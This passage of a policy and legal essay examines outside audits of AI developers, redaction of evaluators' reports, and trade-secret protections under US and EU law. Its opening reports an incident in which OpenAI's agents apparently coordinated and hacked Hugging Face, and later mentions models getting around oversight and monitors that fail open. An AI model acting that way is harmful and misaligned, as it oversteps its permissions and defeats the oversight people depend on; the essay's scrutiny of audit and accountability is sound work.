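OpenAI gave other feedback on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR stood by its conclusions, but wrote that it had been aware throughout that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

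OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### Whether limited access was better than none

Critics called the team too small and the scope far too narrow. They objected that OpenAI could tell the public that independent researchers had investigated, even though it had set the limits, could cut the text and would decide whether to invite METR back. Some thought METR should have refused to continue unless OpenAI widened the period under investigation, because the agents had been communicating before the attack began. Goyal and colleagues also cite the investigation's limits as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved.

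The investigators reasonably replied that a refusal would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, and theirs was the only external investigation. In a short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) said that OpenAI's cooperation set "an excellent precedent".

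The investigation gives both sides some support. The original plan was for two days on site. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. METR substantially revised its report as a result. OpenAI therefore gave more access than the agreement required. Without that additional access, to which the investigators had no right, the report would have been worse.

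The investigation was clearly better than nothing for the seven questions it covered, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards work. The main danger is that people will cite it as good evidence on that question. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described the investigation fairly narrowly, as an assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". An evaluator that accepts a narrow scope should at least list the exclusions, and METR did so in its report.

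### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

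Both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to Stan's summary of the Reuters report.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't cover all of its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it said, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

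Anthropic's exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but the company could send corrections or publish a reply. Readers also have the least reason to trust a firm with no record in the field, and Anthropic's right to approve what the firm publishes gives them even less. If Anthropic treats Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty would need Anthropic's permission to publish.

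OpenAI's position is closer to its promise and matches the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. How much auditors can publish then depends largely on what OpenAI considers confidential. A company with a broad enough definition could remove most of a critical finding without asking to approve the report.

Apollo Research's pilot partly closes that gap. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the cut affects the conclusion and readers' ability to assess it. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI requested a cut because a finding was embarrassing, since most embarrassing details about an unreleased model are also confidential. But OpenAI would gain less from a dishonest request, because Apollo may tell readers how the cut affects the conclusion.

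The terms are stricter about information from employees. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Under these terms, an auditor who heard about the refund monitor's Christmas timeouts from an engineer would have to find the failures in the logs or get the company to confirm them. This is reasonable protection against one employee's mistake, but if the logs no longer existed, the company could also keep a true remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers would still learn that the company had declined to confirm something.

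In another of the November pilots, OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run so far for METR to examine. METR will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It could therefore investigate a problem that OpenAI hadn't thought of, but only in that run.

### When a secret is also evidence of risk

Even with better contracts, the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

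OpenAI's cuts to the Hugging Face report are an example. Details of how the company trained its internal model could help a competitor build a similar one, but they could also help outsiders judge why the model behaved as it did and whether the next one might do the same. Similarly, raw reasoning is some of the best available evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but rivals can learn from it or train their own models on it.

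Auditors can sometimes publish a safety finding without revealing a trade secret by describing the finding less precisely. Suppose an auditor finds that a refund agent's routing program pays a refund if the monitor hasn't responded within five seconds. Publishing that detail could help fraudsters. The auditor could instead write that the agent sometimes pays refunds that no monitor has checked. Shops would learn what they need to know before buying the agent, and the company would keep the five-second limit and the design of its code secret.

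Even in this easy case, readers of the vaguer sentence can't judge how often the fault is likely to occur, and a rival auditor can't check the finding. The sentence also alerts fraudsters that there is a fault to look for. Delaying publication may therefore work better when the company can repair the fault. The auditor could tell the company at once, wait 30 days for a fix and then publish the details.

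Neither method works well for a training technique that remains valuable for years, or for a fault that the company can't fix. In those cases, most of the agreements described here let the company decide whether the public's interest in the evidence outweighs its own interest in keeping the secret.

### Explaining the cuts

Readers of a redacted report can't tell on their own whether a black bar covers a customer's name or the most important finding. A redaction statement reduces this harm because it comes from someone who has read the missing text.

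The value of a redaction statement depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was subjective and that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note. A reader who disagreed with METR's conclusions might have wanted those details. A redaction statement also covers only what the evaluator saw. METR could truthfully say that OpenAI had cut nothing else important from the Hugging Face report, even though the agreement had ruled out any study of OpenAI's safeguards.

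Evaluators could tell readers more by listing each cut and the reason for it. In the refund audit, they might write that the company removed one sentence about monitor failures because fraudsters could use it, that the auditor agreed, and that the full sentence will appear once the company fixes the fault. A long report might need dozens of entries, and a carelessly worded entry could reveal the secret. But a company will probably make fewer weak requests if it has to write "trade secret" beside each one, and readers can see whether most of the cuts fall in the section on safeguards.

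Some evaluators also limit the reasons for redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses AI models for biological risks, withholds protected intellectual property and information that could help someone cause harm. Its rules do not let developers redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

When the two sides still disagree, a neutral referee could decide instead of the company. The refund company and its auditor could choose one before the audit starts, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, and give them ten days to rule on any disputed passage. Courts sometimes appoint outsiders to handle disputes over confidential documents. The company would have to trust another person with its secrets, but only with the few passages in dispute. Finding a suitable referee may be harder, since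 many people who understand the most advanced AI systems have worked for the companies that build them or for the evaluators.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to standardise the terms of audits. Its AEF-1 standard includes a checklist and sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. For example, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used the standard.

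A common checklist makes audits easier to compare and gives a small evaluator something to cite when a company asks for more control. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are about to. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the discussions from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what that question required, and a less open organization could have reported only the "No". Scientific journals often also ask about earlier ties, and *PNAS* counts those from the previous 48 months.

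AEF-1's rule on control applies to the company under evaluation but not to its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI appointed Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November. If Anthropic still has that stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent it from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The gap in the rule should worry developers as much as the public, because a developer that hands its scaffold to an auditor will want to know whether a rival owns part of that auditor.

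Bak-Coleman (2026) also objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their staff and donors. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, but it is a good reason for people outside the field to help write the next version.

The Forum asked more of companies in its open letter of September 2026, calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and for companies to limit the scope of confidentiality agreements. Under its proposal, evaluators could publish their findings and evidence subject only to a redaction process with a time limit, so that a company couldn't stall a report indefinitely. Companies could cut material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

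Those conditions would rule out Anthropic's right to approve new firms. They might not have changed OpenAI's cuts to the Hugging Face report much, because OpenAI cited intellectual property and the letter doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is critical. The letter also calls for evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with company boards, so the refund company's directors could read about the five-second limit even if the public couldn't.

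The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also says that companies should not sue or otherwise retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and that evaluators need reliable funding. It would be harder to stop a company from choosing a different evaluator next time. Bak-Coleman makes the same criticism of AEF-1, and METR's account of its own judgement calls suggests the concern is realistic. If the refund company had to appoint its auditor for five years, or if an outside body assigned one, the auditor would have less to lose by publishing a finding the company disliked.

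## What governments may demand and must keep secret

Unlike a hired auditor, an agency with the legal power to demand the refund company's prompt doesn't have to negotiate for it. The company depends on laws that limit what officials can do with the prompt. In the United States, a federal official who knowingly leaks it commits a crime, and the agency can usually refuse public requests for it. The Constitution offers weaker protection. It may require a government that publishes a trade secret to pay the owner, but often only if the government had promised to keep the secret.

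Suppose a federal agency investigating complaints about automated refunds orders the company to hand over its prompt, permission table and three months of refund logs.

### The criminal ban on leaks

The main ban, section 1905 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*, 2021), forbids federal officers and employees from disclosing business information they receive through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An offender faces up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal.

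The section covers a company's processes, operations and "style of work" as well as its trade secrets, so an official couldn't safely publish the refund agent's 20-step limit even if it were too ordinary to be a trade secret.

The ban doesn't apply to state officials or expressly cover most contractors, so an agency that hired a consultant to read the routing code would also need a confidentiality agreement. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court read section 1905 to require that the official knew the information was confidential, which would exclude many honest mistakes. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the section. Prosecutors rarely use it. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, which draws on federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions for fiscal year 2026.

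### Requests from the public

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else. Federal courts in Washington define "trade secret" narrowly for this exemption, as something used to make a product, so the refund company would probably rely on the second category.

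For decades, most courts treated business information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The trial court ordered the release because it didn't think the harm to shops would be substantial. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020).

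The Court ruled for the grocers, six to three. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), it held that information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information can be confidential without that assurance. The three dissenters would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

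This test favors the refund company. Its access limits and confidentiality agreements help to prove both that the prompt is a trade secret and that the company treats it as private. The test concerns the owner's habits, so it would matter less that Anthropic and xAI publish some of their prompts. But the company would have a problem if its agent regularly recited the prompt to customers.

Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency can generally withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by an exemption. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York applied that rule to Exemption 4 and said the protected interests were the owner's commercial or financial ones. So the company should be ready to explain how publication would hurt it, although it no longer has to prove *substantial* competitive harm.

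### How to mark and defend the prompt

The refund company would do most of its work before anyone asks for the prompt:

1. It asks the agency to confirm in writing that it will keep the material confidential.
2. It marks the passages it considers confidential and cites Exemption 4 beside them.
3. It attaches a short statement of who can read those passages and what a rival or fraudster could do with them.
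4. If someone requests the prompt, the agency normally notifies the company and gives it time to object, under an executive order from 1987.
5. If the agency rejects the objection, it explains why in writing before releasing anything. The company can then ask a court to block the release.

Under *Chrysler v. Brown*, the company can't enforce section 1905 itself, but it can ask a court to overturn an agency decision that would break the law. Courts usually judge the decision on the material the agency had at the time, so the company should present its best evidence to the agency.

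The company should not mark every page "confidential," because FOIA requires an agency to release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones. An official who sees that marking beside an instruction to ask for an order number may take the other markings less seriously.

| Material | What the company should do | Likely response to a public request |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask for an order number | Leave it unmarked | Release |
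| Fraud patterns | Mark them and explain how fraudsters could avoid them | Withhold |
| $100 approval limit | Mark it and explain that a fraudster could split a claim | Probably withhold, unless the limit is already well known |
| Customers' names in the logs | Mark them as personal information | Withhold under a separate privacy exemption |

Under the Justice Department's own FOIA rules, a company's confidentiality markings expire after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period. Some agencies also have stricter confidentiality laws. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can't release under FOIA material it obtained by compulsory order while investigating possible lawbreaking.

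FOIA's exemptions don't allow an agency to withhold information from Congress, and they don't apply to the states, which have their own public records laws. A legislature can also pass a law that requires publication, and a company would then have to rely on the Constitution.

### Monsanto and the promise of confidentiality

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided how that rule applies to trade secrets in government files.

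Monsanto made pesticides, which companies had to register with the federal government before selling them in the United States. Applicants had to submit health, safety and environmental data. In 1978, Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish that data even if the company called it a trade secret. Monsanto sued, and a trial court permanently barred the EPA from using the new provisions.

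The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them that way, as Missouri's did.

The Court then asked whether publication would take that property, which depended on whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested in and submitted the data. The rules had changed twice, so the Court divided the data into three periods. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) describes these periods in detail.

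| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said then | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA could not publish data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

For the first period, Monsanto could point to section 1905, which already made leaks a crime. The Court replied that the section doesn't guarantee companies confidentiality, and that in a heavily regulated industry Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might choose to disclose the data. Justice O'Connor disagreed on this point and would have treated publishing the earliest data as a taking.

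In the middle period, the government had made an explicit promise, and a company could reasonably rely on it.

Companies that filed after 1978 knew that the EPA might publish their data and submitted it anyway in return for the right to sell. If Monsanto valued its secrets more than the American market, the Court said, it could choose to sell its pesticides only abroad. But the conditions for selling in the United States still had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

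Even for the middle period, the Court didn't forbid publication. The government may take property if it pays, so Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation afterwards. A promise of confidentiality therefore gives a company a possible claim for money, but not necessarily a way to keep its secret.

The 1978 law let the EPA publish safety data but generally not manufacturing and quality control processes. A similar law for refund agents could let a regulator publish how many frauds each monitor missed in tests while keeping the fraud patterns secret.

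### Tobacco ingredients and drug prices

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), by contrast, the federal appeals court in Boston held that a Massachusetts disclosure law was an unconstitutional taking. The law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and it allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to health. The companies had kept their recipes secret for decades.

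The tobacco companies knew about the law before they had to file, so they should have lost on a simple reading of *Monsanto*. The lead opinion distinguished the two cases by what the companies received in return. Monsanto got a federal registration and, under the 1978 law, ten years of exclusive use of some of its data. Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a legal product. The opinion also expressed doubt that brand-by-brand lists would do much for public health. The judges who ruled for the companies didn't all join one opinion, which makes the case a weaker precedent.

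It isn't obvious why a pesticide registration is a benefit and permission to sell cigarettes is not. In both cases, a company had to give up a secret or leave the market. The Ninth Circuit treated market access as enough in *Stolfi*, a case about an Oregon law on drug prices. The law requires manufacturers that sharply raise a price to report their costs, profits and reasons to the state, and officials may publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The trial judge thought companies got nothing in return. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025 because manufacturers that valued their secrets more than sales in Oregon could stop selling there.

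However, the manufacturers had argued that *every* publication under the Oregon law would be a taking unless the state compensated them at the same time. Oregon hadn't yet published any of the information they had claimed as trade secrets. A company could still sue over a particular publication and might win, since the effect on its business would depend on what the state released.

The manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack a reasonable expectation of secrecy. In June 2026, the Court asked for the federal government's views before deciding whether to take the case. It does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan, 2026). xAI (2026) filed a brief supporting the manufacturers, arguing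 that the *Stolfi* ruling also threatens the secrecy of its training data.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI had its own dispute with California over AB 2013, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, rough size and whether it contains copyrighted material. It has no exception for trade secrets, as the research institute LawAI points out.

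xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law takes its secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. On the takings claim, he found that xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets and said that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on its speech claim, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

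xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the order. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The outcome of xAI's case may depend on how much detail California demands. OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly general summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that if the state accepts these, xAI will struggle to show that the law requires it to reveal anything valuable. xAI's best argument may be that the law covers models released as far back as January 2022, when developers had no notice of it.

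### A law that published prompts

A law requiring companies to publish their full system prompts would be easier to challenge than AB 2013, which requires only a summary that can leave out trade secrets. The refund company could also avoid xAI's mistake by showing the judge its fraud patterns under seal and explaining what they had cost to learn.

It could still lose. In the states the Ninth Circuit covers, including California, officials would argue that a company that wrote its prompt after the law passed knew it would have to publish it. The company could reply that customer-service software, unlike pesticides and drugs, has no long history of regulation. That reply is strongest for prompts written before the law. A legislature could therefore give a year's notice and cover only prompts still in use after that, because most companies would have rewritten theirs by then. But the refund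 company might carry its fraud patterns over to its new prompt and could say it developed them when it had every reason to expect secrecy.

In Massachusetts, the company would have a better case because it could cite *Philip Morris*. A court there might ask what the state gave the company in return, and why customers needed the exact fraud patterns to judge whether the agent was safe.

The company could also argue that the law forced it to speak. The Ninth Circuit treated the Oregon price reports as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it had ruled against California's demand that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested issues. Grok's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims looks more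 like those reports than the refund company's instructions about returned kettles do, so xAI might have a stronger speech claim.

A court might strike down only part of such a law. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

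### Reporting a secret in confidence

An agency may also learn a company's secret from an employee or auditor, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who report suspected lawbreaking in confidence. Under section 1833(b) of Title 18, they are immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose the secret to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official solely for that purpose, or in a court document filed under seal.

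The protection is limited. Someone who sends the refund agent's prompt to a newspaper, posts it online or shares it with a safety organisation gets no immunity under this section, even if the prompt proves that the company broke the law. The section refers to an "individual", so it protects an audit firm's engineer more clearly than the firm itself. It doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the evidence. It also doesn't address claims for breach of contract, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower.

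Some safety concerns don't involve a suspected violation of law. Suppose an engineer finds that the routing program pays refunds when the monitor fails to respond. If the company has told shops that the monitor checks every refund, the engineer could reasonably suspect unlawful deception and report it. If the company has promised nothing, the design may be careless but legal, and the engineer would be taking a risk by sending the code to an official. The problem is more serious when a developer's agent shows signs of a dangerous ability that no law prohibits. Some newer AI laws protect reports of danger more directly.

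Whistleblowers may also have to prove their purpose in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the judge let the suit go ahead because the record didn't yet contain the facts needed to support that defence. An engineer in the same position would do well to speak to a lawyer first and take only the files relevant to the violation.

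### Whether agencies should release more

Scholars disagree about whether agencies keep too many of these secrets. Christopher Morten, a law professor, argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) that they do. He writes that agencies hold a great deal of information the public needs and accept companies' secrecy claims too readily, partly because they overestimate the legal risks of disclosure.

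Morten wants agencies to give selected outsiders, such as researchers and journalists, access to secrets on conditions that prevent competitors from exploiting them. Section 1905 leaves room for this because it bans only disclosures that the law doesn't authorise, and an agency with the necessary powers can authorise some by regulation. *Monsanto* also supports his proposal, because a company that submits data under a published sharing rule can't easily claim that it expected complete secrecy.

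In the refund investigation, the agency could let university researchers read the prompt and logs in its offices. The researchers might publish the share of refunds that went out while the monitor was down, but not the fraud patterns. Journalists and shops would learn something they probably could not have obtained through FOIA, and rivals would gain little.

One objection is that advance notice shouldn't settle the matter. Richard Epstein, another law professor, criticised that part of *Monsanto* in 2004. If a government that gives notice can take a secret without paying for it, the constitutional protection is worth very little to a company that can't afford to leave the market. Morten's conditions partly answer this, because a secret that competitors can't use keeps much of its value.

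Opponents of wider release also worry that companies will tell agencies less. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the broader protection after *Argus Leader* could make some companies more willing to share information. This concern is serious for government testers who rely on voluntary access to AI models, but less so when an agency can compel disclosure, though a company can still answer narrowly or go to court.

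Controlled access would also require an agency with enough staff to examine secrecy claims, choose the readers and enforce the conditions. By December 2023, drug manufacturers had reportedly claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports to Oregon, which supports Morten's complaint that companies claim secrecy too freely. The agency would have to choose readers fairly, since officials might prefer researchers who were unlikely to embarrass them.

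Giving more people access would also make leaks more likely, though an agency could use the same safeguards as a developer that admits auditors, such as keeping the files on its own computers.

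## What AI laws require developers to show and let them redact

Most of the new AI laws regulate the developers of large models, so the refund company could comply without showing anyone its scaffold. Developers the laws do cover can usually redact trade secrets from what they publish. The laws differ mainly in whether an official receives the full version and whether anyone checks that the redacted parts were really secret.

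### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include the large language models inside most agents. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe how more sensitive information about these models goes to fewer people under the Act. Authorities can get detailed technical documentation, companies that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

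The technical documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model, the results of its evaluations, and the kinds of AI system the model can be built into, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The developer must keep it up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation rules for models come closest to covering scaffolding in a further requirement for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also describe, where applicable, how the software components fit together.

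Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. OpenAI's embedded evaluators get far less access under the pilots the company announced in November.

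The regulation also protects the evaluators' secrets. The Commission can require a developer to turn off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.

It is less clear how much scaffolding the European Commission could see. Its Article 92 powers concern the model, so it could probably demand a developer's scaffold only as part of evaluating a model. That could still give it access to a lot of scaffolding, because judging how dangerous a model is as an agent requires running it in a scaffold. As of April 2026, the Commission described its thinking on regulating agents as preliminary.

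When the same company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with Codex, the AI Office can also supervise the agent under Article 75, but it can enforce only the duties that the Act places on that kind of agent. The Act requires detailed documentation of the whole system for "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit but not handling refunds for an online shop.

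The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation took effect on 10 August. A developer that refuses access or withholds documents risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only four months old, so there has been little time to see how much of a scaffold the Commission will ask for.

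### How the Commission tests a claim of secrecy

A developer can't withhold its source code from the Commission on the ground that the code is secret, but Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, makes an exception where the Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure, such as to reveal misconduct in the public interest.

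Independent experts have the same duty of confidentiality. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with any AI developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Unlike the AI Evaluator Forum's rule on control, this check covers competitors of the company under evaluation as well as the company itself. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one.

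If the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine, it can make the developer defend its secrecy claims one by one:

1. The developer identifies the passages it considers secret and justifies each claim.
2. It supplies a redacted version, with a short description of every cut that doesn't itself reveal the secret.
3. If it doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
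4. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the developer, which has one week to object.
5. If the developer objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision to disclose the material, at least one week after notifying the developer.

The delay gives the developer time to ask an EU court to intervene. German courts have weighed similar interests in competition cases. In 2024, Germany's Federal Supreme Court required any disclosure of trade secrets to be suitable, necessary and appropriate, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

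This procedure puts the burden of justifying confidentiality on the developer, which makes it harder to mark every page confidential. But it applies only once the Commission has opened a case, and disclosure may be limited to another party's lawyers.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk.

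That chapter covers more of the scaffold than the Act's own documentation rules do. Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report that includes the model's system prompt, and it gives the Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework. The developer is also supposed to test the model with scaffolding and tools like those the model will have in real use.

The developer must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception may matter in practice because there are few qualified evaluators.

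The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outsiders can't check whether a cut was justified, so they have to trust that the AI Office has read the original.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

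A customer can sometimes use European data protection law to find out how an automated system reached a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that this was a trade secret.

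The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in terms an ordinary person could understand. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be acceptable to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result.

If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling also stopped Austria from applying a law that generally let companies refuse to answer whenever doing so would endanger a trade secret.

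Suppose the refund agent marks a European customer as a likely fraudster and refuses all further refunds without any employee reviewing the case. The customer could ask why, and the company might answer that two earlier claims for the same item had counted heavily and that the agent would probably have paid if there had been only one. If the company thought even that answer would reveal its fraud rules, it would have to show the rules to the authority, which might let the customer see part of the explanation and keep the rest secret.

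The right applies only to automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Losing $60 on a kettle may not qualify, and a decision that an employee genuinely reviewed wouldn't. The customer would also learn only about one decision, not about the agent's safety in general. Still, the ruling settles who decides when a company and an outsider disagree about a secret. Most audit agreements in the AI industry leave that decision to the company.

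### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, summaries of its risk assessments, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require it to use outside evaluators. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting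 in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

SB 53 doesn't mention system prompts, tools or permissions. A developer still has to address them in part, because its framework must describe its safeguards and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer could meet this requirement by saying that it uses monitors to review its agents' actions, without publishing the monitors' instructions.

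The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

But SB 53 has no clause that lets officials see the unredacted documents on request. SB 1047, the broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to give the Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols, according to LegiPlex.

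California receives some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries and developers' reports of serious safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterward (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

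The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's redaction rule almost word for word, including the flat five-year period for keeping the unredacted version. If a developer published its framework in 2027 and its model, still in use, caused an accident in 2033, the developer could already have lawfully deleted the unredacted version.

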